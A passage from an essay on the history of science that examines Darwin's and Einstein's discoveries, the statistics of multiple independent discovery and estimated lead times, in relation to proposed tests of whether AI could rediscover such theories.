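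Darwin's own forecasts are the strongest part of van Wyhe's case. In October 1846, having written or edited ten books from the *Beagle* voyage, he told Hooker that he would write some papers on marine animals, which might take a year, and then spend five years on species. That implied publication around the end of 1852. But the papers grew into a study of all known barnacles, living and fossil, which took eight years, and he reckoned he lost one or two of those to illness. He began sorting his species notes on 9 September 1854, the day he finished packing up the borrowed specimens, and the *Origin* came out just over five years later, in November 1859. The match with his forecast is partly luck, because he had been writing a much longer book since May 1856 and cut it down only after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a similar theory in June 1858.

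Van Wyhe's case is also most open to challenge on the barnacles. *Darwin's Delay* (Buchanan and Bradley, 2017) replies that nothing forced Darwin to take on the whole group, and that doing so guaranteed a long delay. Buchanan and Bradley argue that he wanted the standing of a specialist because he doubted himself, and that such doubt is hard to separate from fear. A letter from Darwin supports their view. Hooker had remarked in 1845 that he would not trust a writer on species who had no experience as a specialist naturalist, and Darwin answered that this was "painfully" true of himself. Van Wyhe points to the same letter, because Darwin goes on to say that he will attempt the work anyway. Buchanan and Bradley also describe Darwin's openness as selective. Van Wyhe partly agrees, accepting that Darwin usually kept natural selection to himself even when he talked freely about evolution. *That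 Darwin Delayed the Publication of His Theory for Twenty Years* (van Wyhe, 2024) repeats his original conclusion.

In 1844 Darwin did not yet have the theory he published in 1859. The barnacle work taught him how much wild animals vary in every part, and he solved the problems of divergence and sterile insects only in the 1850s. This evidence contradicts the idea that he withheld a finished theory out of terror, though a milder worry about whether specialists would take him seriously probably did help to lengthen the barnacle work.

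### Darwin on his own mind

Darwin described his abilities in the *Autobiography*, most of which he wrote in 1876. He wrote that he had "no great quickness of apprehension or wit", unlike his friend Thomas Huxley. He said that his ability to follow long abstract arguments was very limited, that he would never have succeeded at mathematics, and that he could not remember a date or a line of poetry for more than a few days. He rated his invention and judgement as equal to those of any fairly successful lawyer or doctor. He thought he was better than most people at noticing things that are easily missed, but credited his success mostly to his love of science, patience and industry. He added that he had never had to earn a living.

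Darwin's testimony strongly supports denying premise 3, that general intelligence was the main cause of the discovery, but it has obvious weaknesses. He was habitually modest, and people judge their quickness against the company they keep, which for him included some of the cleverest men in England. He conceded that nobody can analyse his own mind correctly. His memory of the discovery was also unreliable. He dated his reading of Malthus to October instead of September, and claimed to have begun by collecting facts "without any theory", although his notebooks are full of theory from the start.

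Francis Darwin said that his father wrote his autobiographical recollections for his children, so Darwin had less reason to pose in them than Newton had in the priority dispute with Leibniz. Parts of Darwin's description of himself also fit other evidence. He kept thirty to forty portfolios of notes, and he wrote down every fact that seemed to contradict him because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. These habits are evidence for what he said about his industry and method, but not that his reasoning was ordinary. He himself pointed out that nobody could have written the *Origin* without some power of reasoning. His account is good evidence that he did not feel quick, but we can't infer from it how he would have scored on an intelligence test. Catharine Cox's later estimate of his IQ also had to rely on biographical records.

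### One idea or twenty years

How much of the discovery was Darwin's depends on whether it includes gathering the evidence. Kostas Kampourakis objects to treating him as a hero, because communities do science and Darwin had experiences and resources that most others lacked. The biochemist Larry Moran quotes this objection in *Darwin Mythology* (2024), a post on his blog Sandwalk, and answers that some scientists really are far better than the rest at seeing the big picture. Both points fit the record. Gould, the breeders and many correspondents supplied facts that Darwin could not have gathered alone, but he put them together and kept finding where the resulting argument failed. Premise 1 is true of the argument and of the long effort to make it work, but not of the evidence.

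A rediscovery test would probably focus on the argument. A machine might be given everything in print by September 1838, including Malthus, and asked how species change. If it produced the four premises and the conclusion, it would match what Darwin had by that winter, which would be impressive. But this would not show that it could notice the problem of divergence, or spend years checking whether wild animals vary enough. The question would also tell the machine which problem to solve. Shortly after finishing the *Origin*, Darwin told Lyell that it had been harder "to see what the problems were than to solve them".

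A time limit would also distort the picture. An examiner who looked at what Darwin had published by 1846 would have found a productive geologist who also did some zoology and had no theory of evolution. Gruber studied creative people as working within a "network of enterprise" (MDWiki, *Howard Gruber*). Darwin's work fits this well, because his barnacle study began as one of several projects and later supplied evidence for another.

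The idea on its own also made little impression on other scientists. In 1858 the Linnean Society published Wallace's essay and extracts from Darwin's unpublished work. Darwin later remembered only one published notice of them, by a Dublin professor who thought that everything new in the papers was false and everything true in them was old. Darwin concluded that a new view needs to be explained at length. The *Origin* ran to about 500 pages, and its first edition of 1,250 copies sold out on the day of publication.

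## Einstein's papers of 1905 and his road to general relativity

In the spring of 1905, Einstein promised his friend Conrad Habicht four works and called the first, on light, "very revolutionary", in a letter quoted in *Einstein's First Paper on Quanta*. Between March and September he finished five, all without a co-author, including a doctoral dissertation on the size of molecules. He did the work in his spare time. Stachel writes in *How Did Einstein Discover Special Relativity?* that Einstein was the only graduate in his section not to get an academic post and had a wife and baby to support on a patent examiner's pay. Premise 1 therefore looks easier to defend for Einstein than for Darwin. But Einstein built on equations that other physicists had published, and he had been struggling with some of these problems for years.

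### Light quanta

Physicists in 1905 treated light as a wave that obeys James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. This caused trouble when they applied it to the radiation inside a hot oven. Waves in a box can vibrate in infinitely many ways, and the standard theory of heat gives each way the same average energy, so the total is infinite. Einstein began his paper with this absurd result. He then worked out from measurements how the entropy S of high-frequency radiation depends on its volume V, if its energy E and frequency ν stay fixed. In modern notation,

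S − S₀ = k(E/hν) log(V/V₀)

where k and h are constants named after Ludwig Boltzmann and Max Planck. Boltzmann had connected entropy with probability W by the rule S − S₀ = k log(W/W₀). Einstein applied this rule to a gas. If ten molecules move about a box independently, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. For n molecules and any part of the box, it is (V/V₀)ⁿ, so

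S − S₀ = kn log(V/V₀)

The two formulas are the same if n = E/hν. Einstein concluded that high-frequency radiation behaves like a collection of n separate points, each with energy hν. Physicists now call them photons.

Norton (2016), in *How Einstein Did Not Discover*, considers Einstein's inference about light his greatest moment of 1905, but also explains how well prepared he was for it. Scientists already knew that a gas and a dilute solution obey the same pressure law because both contain many independent particles. Einstein had been inferring molecular properties from measurements on liquids since 1901, and he was the one who tried this type of inference on light.

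Norton points out that Einstein ended his paper on light quanta with three applications of the idea. Only one was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, though textbooks often say he proposed light quanta to explain it. If one quantum frees one electron, the electron comes out with at most the quantum's energy, hν, minus the energy p it needs to escape. The American physicist Robert Millikan confirmed this equation in 1916 but still called the idea behind it "reckless". Since a leading expert rejected the idea even after verifying its prediction, it is hard to argue that Einstein merely wrote down what his colleagues already thought.

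### Sugar water and Brownian motion

Some prominent scientists still doubted that atoms existed, and Einstein wanted evidence that would settle the matter. In his dissertation, dated 30 April 1905, he set out to find the radius P of a sugar molecule and Avogadro's number N, the number of molecules in a standard quantity called a mole. This required two equations. Dissolved sugar makes water thicker by an amount that depends on the total volume of the molecules, and therefore on N × P³. The speed at which sugar spreads through water depends on N × P. Others had already published good measurements of both effects, the law of drag on a small sphere and the theory of pressure in solutions. Einstein had discussed solutions with his friend Michele Besso in letters of 1903, and according to a note in the *Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*, he may have had the idea for the method by then. William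 Sutherland, a physicist in Australia, independently derived the equation for the speed of spreading in 1905.

Einstein made a mistake in the other equation. He differentiated some expressions wrongly, so his formula predicted too little thickening for a given volume of molecules. According to the University of Potsdam's *Einstein's Dissertation of 1905*, both examiners missed the error, although one of them, a mathematician, had checked the calculations. Then Jacques Bancelin, a student of the French physicist Jean Perrin, measured an effect almost four times as large as the formula predicted. Einstein rechecked his work, found nothing wrong and in December 1910 asked his former student Ludwig Hopf to look. Within weeks Hopf had found the mistake, and correcting it raised the predicted thickening by a factor of 2.5.

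The correction brought Einstein's value for N close to the modern one. The measured thickening now implied a value of N × P³ that was 2.5 times smaller, while N × P stayed the same, so P fell by a factor of √2.5, or 1.58, and N rose by the same factor. His revised 1906 estimate of 4.15 × 10²³ became 6.56 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Straumann (2008), in *On Einstein's Doctoral Thesis*, calls the dissertation the most quoted of the 1905 papers, because engineers and chemists have so many uses for its results, so a mark based only on correct working would have badly underrated it.

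Less than two weeks later Einstein extended the method to particles large enough to see. The botanist Robert Brown had reported in 1828 that tiny grains in water never stop jittering, and later experimenters had ruled out currents, evaporation and other causes. *Einstein's invention of Brownian motion* (Renn, 2005) recounts that by 1900 collisions with molecules were the most promising explanation left, but the speeds observers measured under the microscope were far too low for it. Einstein knew little about these observations, and wrote in *On the Motion of Small Particles Suspended in Liquids at Rest* (Einstein, 1905) that his information on Brownian motion was too imprecise to judge whether it was the motion he was predicting. He made the prediction from theory, reasoning that a floating grain differs from a dissolved molecule only in size, so it too must wander about.

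His new step was to stop asking about the grain's speed. Molecules change its direction so often that no observer can follow the true path, so he calculated how far it typically gets from its starting point in a time t. Along any one direction, this distance is

λ = √(RTt / 3πkPN)

Here R is the gas constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero, P is now the radius of the grain, and k is now the viscosity of the liquid. Einstein's example was a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at 17°C. In modern units, RT is 8.31 × 290, or about 2,410 joules per mole. Dividing by an N of 6 × 10²³ gives 4.0 × 10⁻²¹. With a radius of 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres and Einstein's viscosity of 1.35 × 10⁻³, 3πkP comes to 6.4 × 10⁻⁹. The first number divided by the second is 6.3 × 10⁻¹³, and the square root of this is 7.9 × 10⁻⁷. The grain therefore moves about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre, or 0.8 microns,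 in one second. In a minute it moves √60 times as far, which is about 6 microns. (The *Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* note that the viscosity he used is really that of water at 9.5°C. At 17°C the first figure should be about 0.9.)

The square root also explains why the measured speeds had made no sense. A grain that moves 0.8 microns in a second moves 0.08 microns in a hundredth of a second, so its apparent speed is ten times higher when the observer looks a hundred times as often. Experimenters could measure distance reliably and use it to calculate N. Perrin did so within a few years and helped convince most of the remaining sceptics. The Polish physicist Marian von Smoluchowski had meanwhile reached nearly the same formula by a different argument.

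### The years before special relativity

When a magnet moves past a loop of wire, a current flows in the wire. The same current flows if the loop moves past the magnet at the same speed. Physicists of the time explained the two cases differently. They believed that space was full of an invisible medium, the ether, which carried light and electrical effects. They thought a magnet moving through the ether created an electric field around it, while a magnet at rest did not. Einstein later wrote that he found it "unbearable" to treat the two cases as different in principle. He concluded that only relative motion matters, so the laws of physics must be the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed.

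This principle of relativity seemed to contradict Maxwell's equations, which the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had developed into the best theory of electricity and light. In Lorentz's theory, light travels through the ether at the same speed c no matter how its source moves. Someone who chases a light ray at half that speed should therefore see it pull away at only c/2, and so could tell that they were moving.

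Einstein recalled that the problem had been his "entire life" for seven years or more. Only a few sentences about it survive in his letters of the time, and Stachel warns that any account of how he solved it is at best a plausible conjecture. Stachel and Norton nevertheless agree on the outline. In 1895, at sixteen, Einstein wrote an essay proposing experiments on the ether. In the summer of 1901 he was still telling Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days, about a new way to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Norton thinks he had stopped believing in it by the end of that year, while Stachel puts the change no later than 1903 or 1904.

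He then tried to replace Lorentz's theory with one in which light leaves its source at speed c, as a bullet leaves a gun. Light from the headlamps of a moving car would travel faster than c relative to the road. This fits the principle of relativity, but Einstein never found equations that also accounted for all the other known effects of electricity and magnetism. He also had to make increasingly strange assumptions to explain Hippolyte Fizeau's experiment on the speed of light in flowing water. Stachel guesses that he spent at least a year on this theory before largely giving it up.

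Einstein found the solution in mid-May 1905, after a day spent arguing over the problem with Besso. He realised that the ordinary rule for adding speeds relies on an assumption about time. Measuring a speed requires synchronised clocks in two places, and he had taken for granted that all observers would agree on which clocks were synchronised.

Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a railway carriage moving at 0.6c. For a passenger, the light reaches the two end walls at the same moment. For someone on the ground, the light also travels at c in both directions, but the rear wall moves towards it and the front wall moves away. If the ground observer measures each wall as one light-second from the lamp, the light reaches the rear wall after 1/1.6 = 0.625 seconds and the front wall after 1/0.4 = 2.5 seconds, so the two arrivals are not simultaneous for that observer. If time works like this,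 light can have the same speed for both people, and Maxwell's equations can stay as they are. Einstein finished the paper in five or six weeks, and the journal received it on 30 June.

Lorentz had already published much of the mathematics. In 1895 he had introduced, as an aid to calculation, a "local time" that varies from place to place. Einstein wrote in 1907 that one needed only to realise that this quantity could "simply be defined as 'time'". Renn finds the same pattern in the work on Brownian motion, where Einstein applied the standard equation for the spread of a dissolved substance to the random motion of a single grain. Renn compares Einstein with Copernicus, who also kept most of the old mathematics and changed what it described. Premise 1 is true of the new interpretation but only partly true of the equations. How close Lorentz and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré came to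 the whole theory is a question for premise 2.

### Two popular stories

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and found nothing. The historians Norton and Stachel don't think that Einstein set out from this one experiment, though many accounts of special relativity begin with it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, for example, presents the theory as Einstein's answer to the result. Norton (2004), in *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity*, says that the experiment played only a minor part in Einstein's thinking. It couldn't have turned him against the theory of light as bullets, because that theory predicts the same result. Stachel gives the experiment more weight, since Lorentz had to add a special assumption to explain it and Einstein found this assumption artificial.

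The other story is that at sixteen Einstein imagined chasing a beam of light and realised that he ought to see a wave standing still. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, writes that Einstein's discomfort with this picture ultimately inspired the theory. Norton doubts that it happened quite as Einstein told it. Einstein first wrote the story down in 1946, and his version relies on Maxwell's equations, which he did not learn until about 1898. The picture also poses no problem for the ether theory, in which an observer moving with the light should see a motionless wave. Norton suspects that it became important later, as an objection to the bullet theory, in which a lamp receding at speed c would leave behind it a frozen wave that anyone could see.

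If Norton is right, a child's question did little to produce special relativity, and Einstein succeeded because he knew the existing theory so well. This complicates Wolf's contrast between good students and people who challenge what they have learned. Einstein challenged the theory only after he had mastered it and spent years failing to repair it in less drastic ways.

### Besso, the reading group and the philosophers

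Besso, an engineer who worked with Einstein at the patent office, is the only person Einstein thanked in the paper on special relativity. He seems to have helped by listening closely and arguing back, and there is no sign that he supplied the solution.

Einstein had also formed a reading group in Bern with Habicht and Maurice Solovine, a philosophy student. They jokingly called it the Olympia Academy. They read Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis*, in which Poincaré says that we have no direct intuition of whether two distant events happen at the same time. They also read the Scottish philosopher David Hume and the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach. Einstein wrote in 1915 that both had influenced him greatly, Hume much more than Mach.

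Norton points out that neither Hume nor Mach analysed whether moving observers agree about simultaneity. He thinks Einstein learned from them that a concept is arbitrary wherever it goes beyond experience. Nobody directly experiences the simultaneity of distant events, so Einstein was free to redefine it. Stachel thinks Hume gave Einstein the more specific idea that time is an aspect of physical processes and doesn't exist independently of them. On either reading, the philosophers made it easier for Einstein to take a radical step but didn't tell him which one. Norton adds that Einstein's courage may have come as much from desperation as from philosophy.

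### Mass and energy

In a short paper of September 1905, Einstein worked out what his theory implied about energy. No puzzling observation prompted the paper, and he needed almost nothing except his own paper of June. He imagined a body at rest that sends out equal flashes of light in opposite directions, with total energy E. The flashes push on it equally, so it stays at rest. According to the June paper, an observer moving past at speed v would measure the energy of the light as E/√(1 − v²/c²), which at low speeds is about ½(E/c²)v² more than E. For this observer, the extra energy must come from the body's energy of motion, ½mv². The body's speed has not changed, so its mass m must have fallen by E/c².

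The effect is tiny in everyday life. A 100-watt lamp gives out about 3.2 × 10⁹ joules in a year, which have a mass of 35 millionths of a gram. Other physicists had already worked out a mass for electromagnetic energy in special cases, but Einstein concluded that all energy has mass.

### From the equivalence principle to the field equations

Special relativity left gravity unexplained. Newton's force acts instantly at any distance, but observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein had what he later called his happiest thought: a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. This led him to the equivalence principle, according to which nobody in a small closed box can tell whether the box is at rest under gravity or accelerating through empty space. The principle holds because gravity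 makes all bodies fall at the same rate, a fact known since Galileo.

The equivalence principle allowed Einstein to work out effects of gravity that nobody had seen. A light ray crosses a box three metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second. If the box is accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second per second, its floor gains ½ × 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, on the ray in that time. Someone inside would see the ray bend down by that distance, which is less than the width of a proton. If acceleration and gravity are equivalent, gravity must bend light too. By similar reasoning, a clock on the ground floor of a building runs slightly slower than one upstairs.

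By 1912 Einstein had a theory of gravitational fields that don't change with time, and he had realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which he didn't know. That summer he asked Grossmann, by then a professor of mathematics in Zurich, for help. On a flat sheet of paper, the distance ds between two nearby points follows from Pythagoras's theorem, ds² = dx² + dy². On a curved surface, the terms need coefficients that change from place to place. Four-dimensional space and time need ten such coefficients at every point, and in Einstein's new theory they replaced Newton's gravitational force. He still had to find the equations for how matter determines them.

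Grossmann found the mathematics they needed in the work of Bernhard Riemann, who had shown in the nineteenth century how to calculate the curvature of a space with any number of dimensions. According to Zahavy, the two men wrote down an expression nearly identical to the one in the finished theory, then rejected it because they wrongly believed it would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 they published a different set of equations, which had no clear geometrical meaning and did not hold in every system of coordinates. Einstein and Besso tested these equations on the planet Mercury. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slowly, and the pull of the other planets could not explain 43 seconds of arc per century of this turning. The new equations accounted for only 18 of those seconds.

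Einstein defended the 1913 theory for about two years. In 1915 he discovered that it couldn't handle rotation properly and that his argument for its uniqueness was faulty, so he went back to the approach he had dropped. He knew that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. In November he presented a paper to the Prussian Academy every week for four weeks, and on the 25th he reached the final equations:

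Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The symbols on the left describe the curvature of space and time. Tᵢₖ describes the matter and energy present, gᵢₖ stands for the ten coefficients, and κ is a constant that sets the strength of gravity.

A week earlier he had calculated the orbit of Mercury again. His equations were not yet final, but they already agreed with the final ones in the empty space around the Sun. They imply that an orbit turns on each circuit by an extra angle of

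6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

where G is Newton's constant, M is the mass of the Sun, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how far it departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 seconds of arc. The planet completes about 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43.

Norton describes Einstein as "working essentially alone" on general relativity. That description fits the physical ideas and the final month, but it understates Grossmann's contribution in 1912 and 1913, when he supplied mathematics that Einstein lacked and wrote half of a joint paper. Premise 1 holds for the whole theory only if it allows for such a collaborator.

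### What was in print by 1911

General relativity owed very little to new data. Newton's law was accurate almost everywhere astronomers had checked it. They had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turned more than the law predicted, and many had blamed an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which they named Vulcan. Einstein used Mercury's orbit to test his equations, not as his starting point. Astronomers first measured the Sun's bending of starlight in 1919, four years after he finished the theory. A machine whose knowledge stopped in 1911 would therefore have nearly all the evidence Einstein had, which makes general relativity a convenient choice for a rediscovery test.

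The machine would also have several of his ideas. Special relativity had been in print since 1905, and in 1908 Hermann Minkowski had recast it as a geometry of four-dimensional space and time. Riemann's work on curvature was decades old, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had turned it into a practical method of calculation by 1901. Most importantly, Einstein's review of 1907 already contained the equivalence principle, the slowing of clocks and the bending of light. If the cutoff came at the end of 1911 and not at the beginning, the machine would have another paper from that year too, in which Einstein predicted how far the Sun should deflect the light of a star. (His figure was half the correct one, because he had not yet allowed for the curvature of space.)

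Norton thinks the equivalence principle had led Einstein by 1907 to look for gravity in the structure of space and time. He argues that a few further requirements then lead "almost uniquely" to general relativity. The theory must agree with Newton's where gravity is weak, it must conserve energy and momentum, and the energy of gravity must itself produce gravity. If he is right, a machine taking Hassabis's test would start with much of the reasoning already done. It would still have to connect gravity with Riemann's geometry and find the equations, which took Einstein until 1915 even with Grossmann's help. But it would already have the equivalence principle, the step that most resembles a sudden insight. To test whether a machine could think of that principle, the cutoff would have to fall before Einstein's 1907 review.

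## Would someone else have made the discovery?

According to premise 2, a landmark discovery would not have come soon without the person who made it. The best-known evidence against this comes from multiple discoveries, in which two or more people independently discover the same thing. But the premise depends on the lead time, meaning how much later someone else would have made the discovery. No archive records this, so historians have to estimate it from rivals who came close, lost work that someone later repeated, and what other scientists of the period were trying to do.

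### The lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a paper listing 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, including the calculus and natural selection. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, they added that the list "could be extended considerably". The Columbia sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases for a 1961 paper and drew a much bolder conclusion. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer.

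Merton argued that scientists usually drop a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it, so most potential multiples are never recorded. Scientists also hurry to publish, which suggests that they expect someone else to make the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. But almost nothing could refute the hypothesis, because even a discovery made by one person can be counted as a multiple that publication cut short.

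Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that geniuses are important even though other scientists would eventually make the same discoveries, because it would take many of them to do it. He called the genius "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". His best example was the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton found 32 discoveries by Kelvin that, as Kelvin later learned, a total of 30 other people had also made. On this account, premise 2 is false for all of these discoveries, but Kelvin is still very unusual.

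Merton also qualified his claim about inevitability, but people who cite him often leave that out. Historians know who solved a problem, but seldom how many others worked on it and failed. He wrote that if fewer people had tried, the discovery might have become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

### How many multiples chance would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that the lists might reflect little more than chance. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and grab one of the 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples attract several hands and others none. If there are on average *m* hands per apple, the share of apples with exactly *k* hands is close to

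P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Statisticians call this the Poisson distribution. With *m* = 1, the share of apples that nobody touches is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. Another 37 per cent have one hand on them, and the remaining 26 per cent have two or more. So if each possible discovery has on average one independent discoverer, 63 per cent of them get made, and 26/63, or about 42 per cent, of those are multiples.

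Merton's list has no entries with fewer than two discoverers, but the rest of it looks very like Price's orchard.

| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarises two studies in which he followed up Price's suggestion. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and that of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that luck plays too large a part for either the "great genius" theory or social determinism to be tenable. In 1979 he compared three explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance ranked first, followed by the spirit of the age and then individual genius.

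Price's model shows why a long list of multiples does not prove that discoveries are inevitable. In the orchard, two in five of the discoveries people make are multiples, yet people miss more than a third of the discoveries available. Similarly, if six people each roll a die and two of them get a six, either one could have skipped their roll and there would still have been a six. But a six was not certain, because six rolls produce none about 33 per cent of the time. A known co-discoverer is good evidence against premise 2 for that discovery, but much weaker evidence against it for discoveries with no known co-discoverer.

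The 37 per cent comes from setting *m* to 1 rather than from a count, since nobody can count the discoveries that everyone missed. The model also fits the last row of the table badly, predicting about one case where there were eleven. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of large multiples in Merton's list, in a list of 1,434 cases that Simonton compiled, in records of protein structures and in influential papers published since 1900. The likely reason is that some discoveries are within reach of many people and others of hardly anyone. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half only 0.2. The overall average is still 1, but missed discoveries and multiples both become more common. Scientists now miss 49 per cent of the possible discoveries, and 55 per cent of those they make are multiples.

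Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. They count two papers as the same breakthrough if each largely replaces the same earlier paper in later citations. This criterion is loose because two rival answers to one question could both meet it. One of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA with a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, which they describe as an independent proposal of the double helix. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray results, and Franklin and Gosling's paper refers to Watson and Crick's model.

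### Whether the discoveries were really the same

Longer lists of multiple discoveries tend to depend on looser descriptions of what was discovered. Historians often credit about a dozen people with discovering the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn's objection that this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". Kuhn thought that these people had found various pieces of the theory, which others soon put together. If he was right, we can't conclude that any one of the dozen would have discovered the theory without the others, and it may have needed most of them.

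This objection doesn't apply to some multiples. Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland and Seki Takakazu in Japan both found a peculiar sequence of fractions, now called the Bernoulli numbers, while looking for a general formula for sums such as 1⁵ + 2⁵ + 3⁵ and so on. Their work came out after their deaths, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713. Their countries had little scientific contact, and a match this exact can't come from vague wording. Whitty suggests that historians of mathematics would do better to compare single theorems than whole theories.

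Stricter counting shrinks the totals but does not make multiples rare. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports on 80 annotated papers from a collection of Nobel Prize-winning work and classes 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, however, the same authors spread one finding over several papers, which has no bearing on premise 2. The other 34, or 43 per cent of the 80, acknowledge that someone else made the same discovery independently.

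### Estimating lead times

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy works out lead times from how often scientists beat each other to a result. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said they had been beaten at least once, but Clancy estimates that the risk on any single project was only about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every finished protein structure, 2.9 per cent of proteins had independent discoverers. If a rival has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing the same idea each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰), so most ordinary papers would have no replacement in that time.

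Important problems attract more people. Papers on proteins with several discoverers had 26 citations after five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Clancy supposes, as an illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone else finds an important idea. The chance that nobody else finds it in 20 years is then only 12 per cent, and the typical wait is between six and seven years. He makes an exception for ideas whose importance is obvious only afterwards, which can go unfound for a long time because few people look for them.

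Unpublished and neglected work is a more direct measure of how long others would have taken, because it leaves them to make the discovery independently. The English chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish showed in the early 1770s that the force between electric charges follows an inverse-square law, but he did not publish the result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it about twelve years later, in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish also found that an electric current is proportional to the voltage, partly by judging the strength of the shocks he gave himself. Georg Ohm published that law 46 years later, in 1827. Biologists took 34 years to rediscover Mendel's laws of inheritance. These examples show that others can take decades to rediscover even a simple, important law. They are not a fair sample, however, because historians remember lost work mainly when the gap was long.

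Inventions show a similar spread. Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate when people could first have made each of 166 inventions. According to Marcellus' *How long do we wait for new inventions*, 64 per cent appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, but 18 per cent came more than a century after it. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) presents this as reassuring, because most useful technologies arrive quite soon after they become possible. The aeroplane needed a light, powerful engine, and the Wright brothers flew within about 15 years of the earliest feasible date. The figures are only a rough guide to cases like Darwin's, because the dates are a model's estimates and a theory has no obvious counterpart to the engine.

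### Calculus and gravity without Newton

Newton kept most of his calculus to himself, so his case is like Cavendish's. Leibniz reached his own version in the autumn of 1675, nine years after Newton's tract of October 1666. Newton wrote two letters for him in 1676, and Leibniz read some of Newton's work in London that autumn, but his manuscripts show that he had his main rules by then. Leibniz also started from sums and differences of infinitely small quantities, whereas Newton started from moving points. But the methods solve the same problems, so it is reasonable to call them one discovery.

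The Scottish mathematician James Gregory was also close behind Newton. In 1668 he published a geometrical proof that finding slopes and finding areas are inverse problems. By 1670 he had the general binomial series, and in 1671 he was producing other series, apparently by the method now named after Brook Taylor. He died in 1675, aged 36. Given the work of Leibniz and Gregory, Newton's lead in the calculus was at most about nine years, and probably less for some parts. For the mathematicians of Europe the lead was zero, because Leibniz published in 1684, before Newton had printed any systematic account. The estimate for the calculus is more secure than for any other great discovery discussed here. If "soon" means within ten years, premise 2 is false for the calculus.

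Newton's lead on universal gravitation may have been several decades. Nobody can give a better figure, because after the *Principia* appeared in 1687 no one was in a position to make the discovery independently. By 1684 Halley, Wren and Hooke all had the inverse-square rule, but none of them could show what orbit it produces. Even with Newton's proofs in front of them, Huygens accepted an inverse-square pull towards the Sun and the planets but rejected the idea that every piece of matter attracts every other, and Leibniz went on explaining the planets' motions by vortices. It is hard to believe that either would have reached universal gravitation by himself within a few years.

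### Natural selection without Darwin

Two people published the idea of natural selection before Darwin thought of it. William Wells, a physician, told the Royal Society in 1813 that people with darker skin might have become common in some regions because they resisted the local diseases better, and compared the process to farmers choosing which animals to breed. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, described natural selection more generally in 1831, in the appendix to a book about timber for warships. Darwin knew of neither until after he published the *Origin*. His lead time for the idea alone is therefore negative, but Wells and Matthew did not pursue it, and almost no one noticed it.

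Wallace is a much stronger rival. He thought of natural selection in February 1858, during a bout of fever in what is now Indonesia, and like Darwin he had Malthus in mind. That was a little over 19 years after Darwin read Malthus and 21 months before the *Origin*. Without Darwin to send his essay to, Wallace would probably have sent it to a journal, as he had done with a paper on species in 1855. But he was not entirely independent of Darwin, whose account of the *Beagle* voyage had helped inspire him to travel. Their theories also differed somewhat. Darwin built his argument on the comparison with domestic breeding, which Wallace rejected in 1858 as a poor guide to nature.

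In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian Peter Bowler imagines a world in which the young Darwin is lost overboard from the *Beagle*. Most naturalists still accept evolution in the later nineteenth century, but they explain it by other means, such as the inheritance of characteristics that animals acquire during their lives. Wallace's essay makes little impression, and biologists don't take natural selection seriously until the early twentieth century. The real history gives Bowler some support, because many biologists who accepted evolution after the *Origin* still doubted, until the 1920s or 1930s, that selection was its main cause. But Wallace wrote very well and lived until 1913, so he would have had half a century to argue his case. The lead time for natural selection as a developed, well-supported theory could be anything from about five years to fifty.

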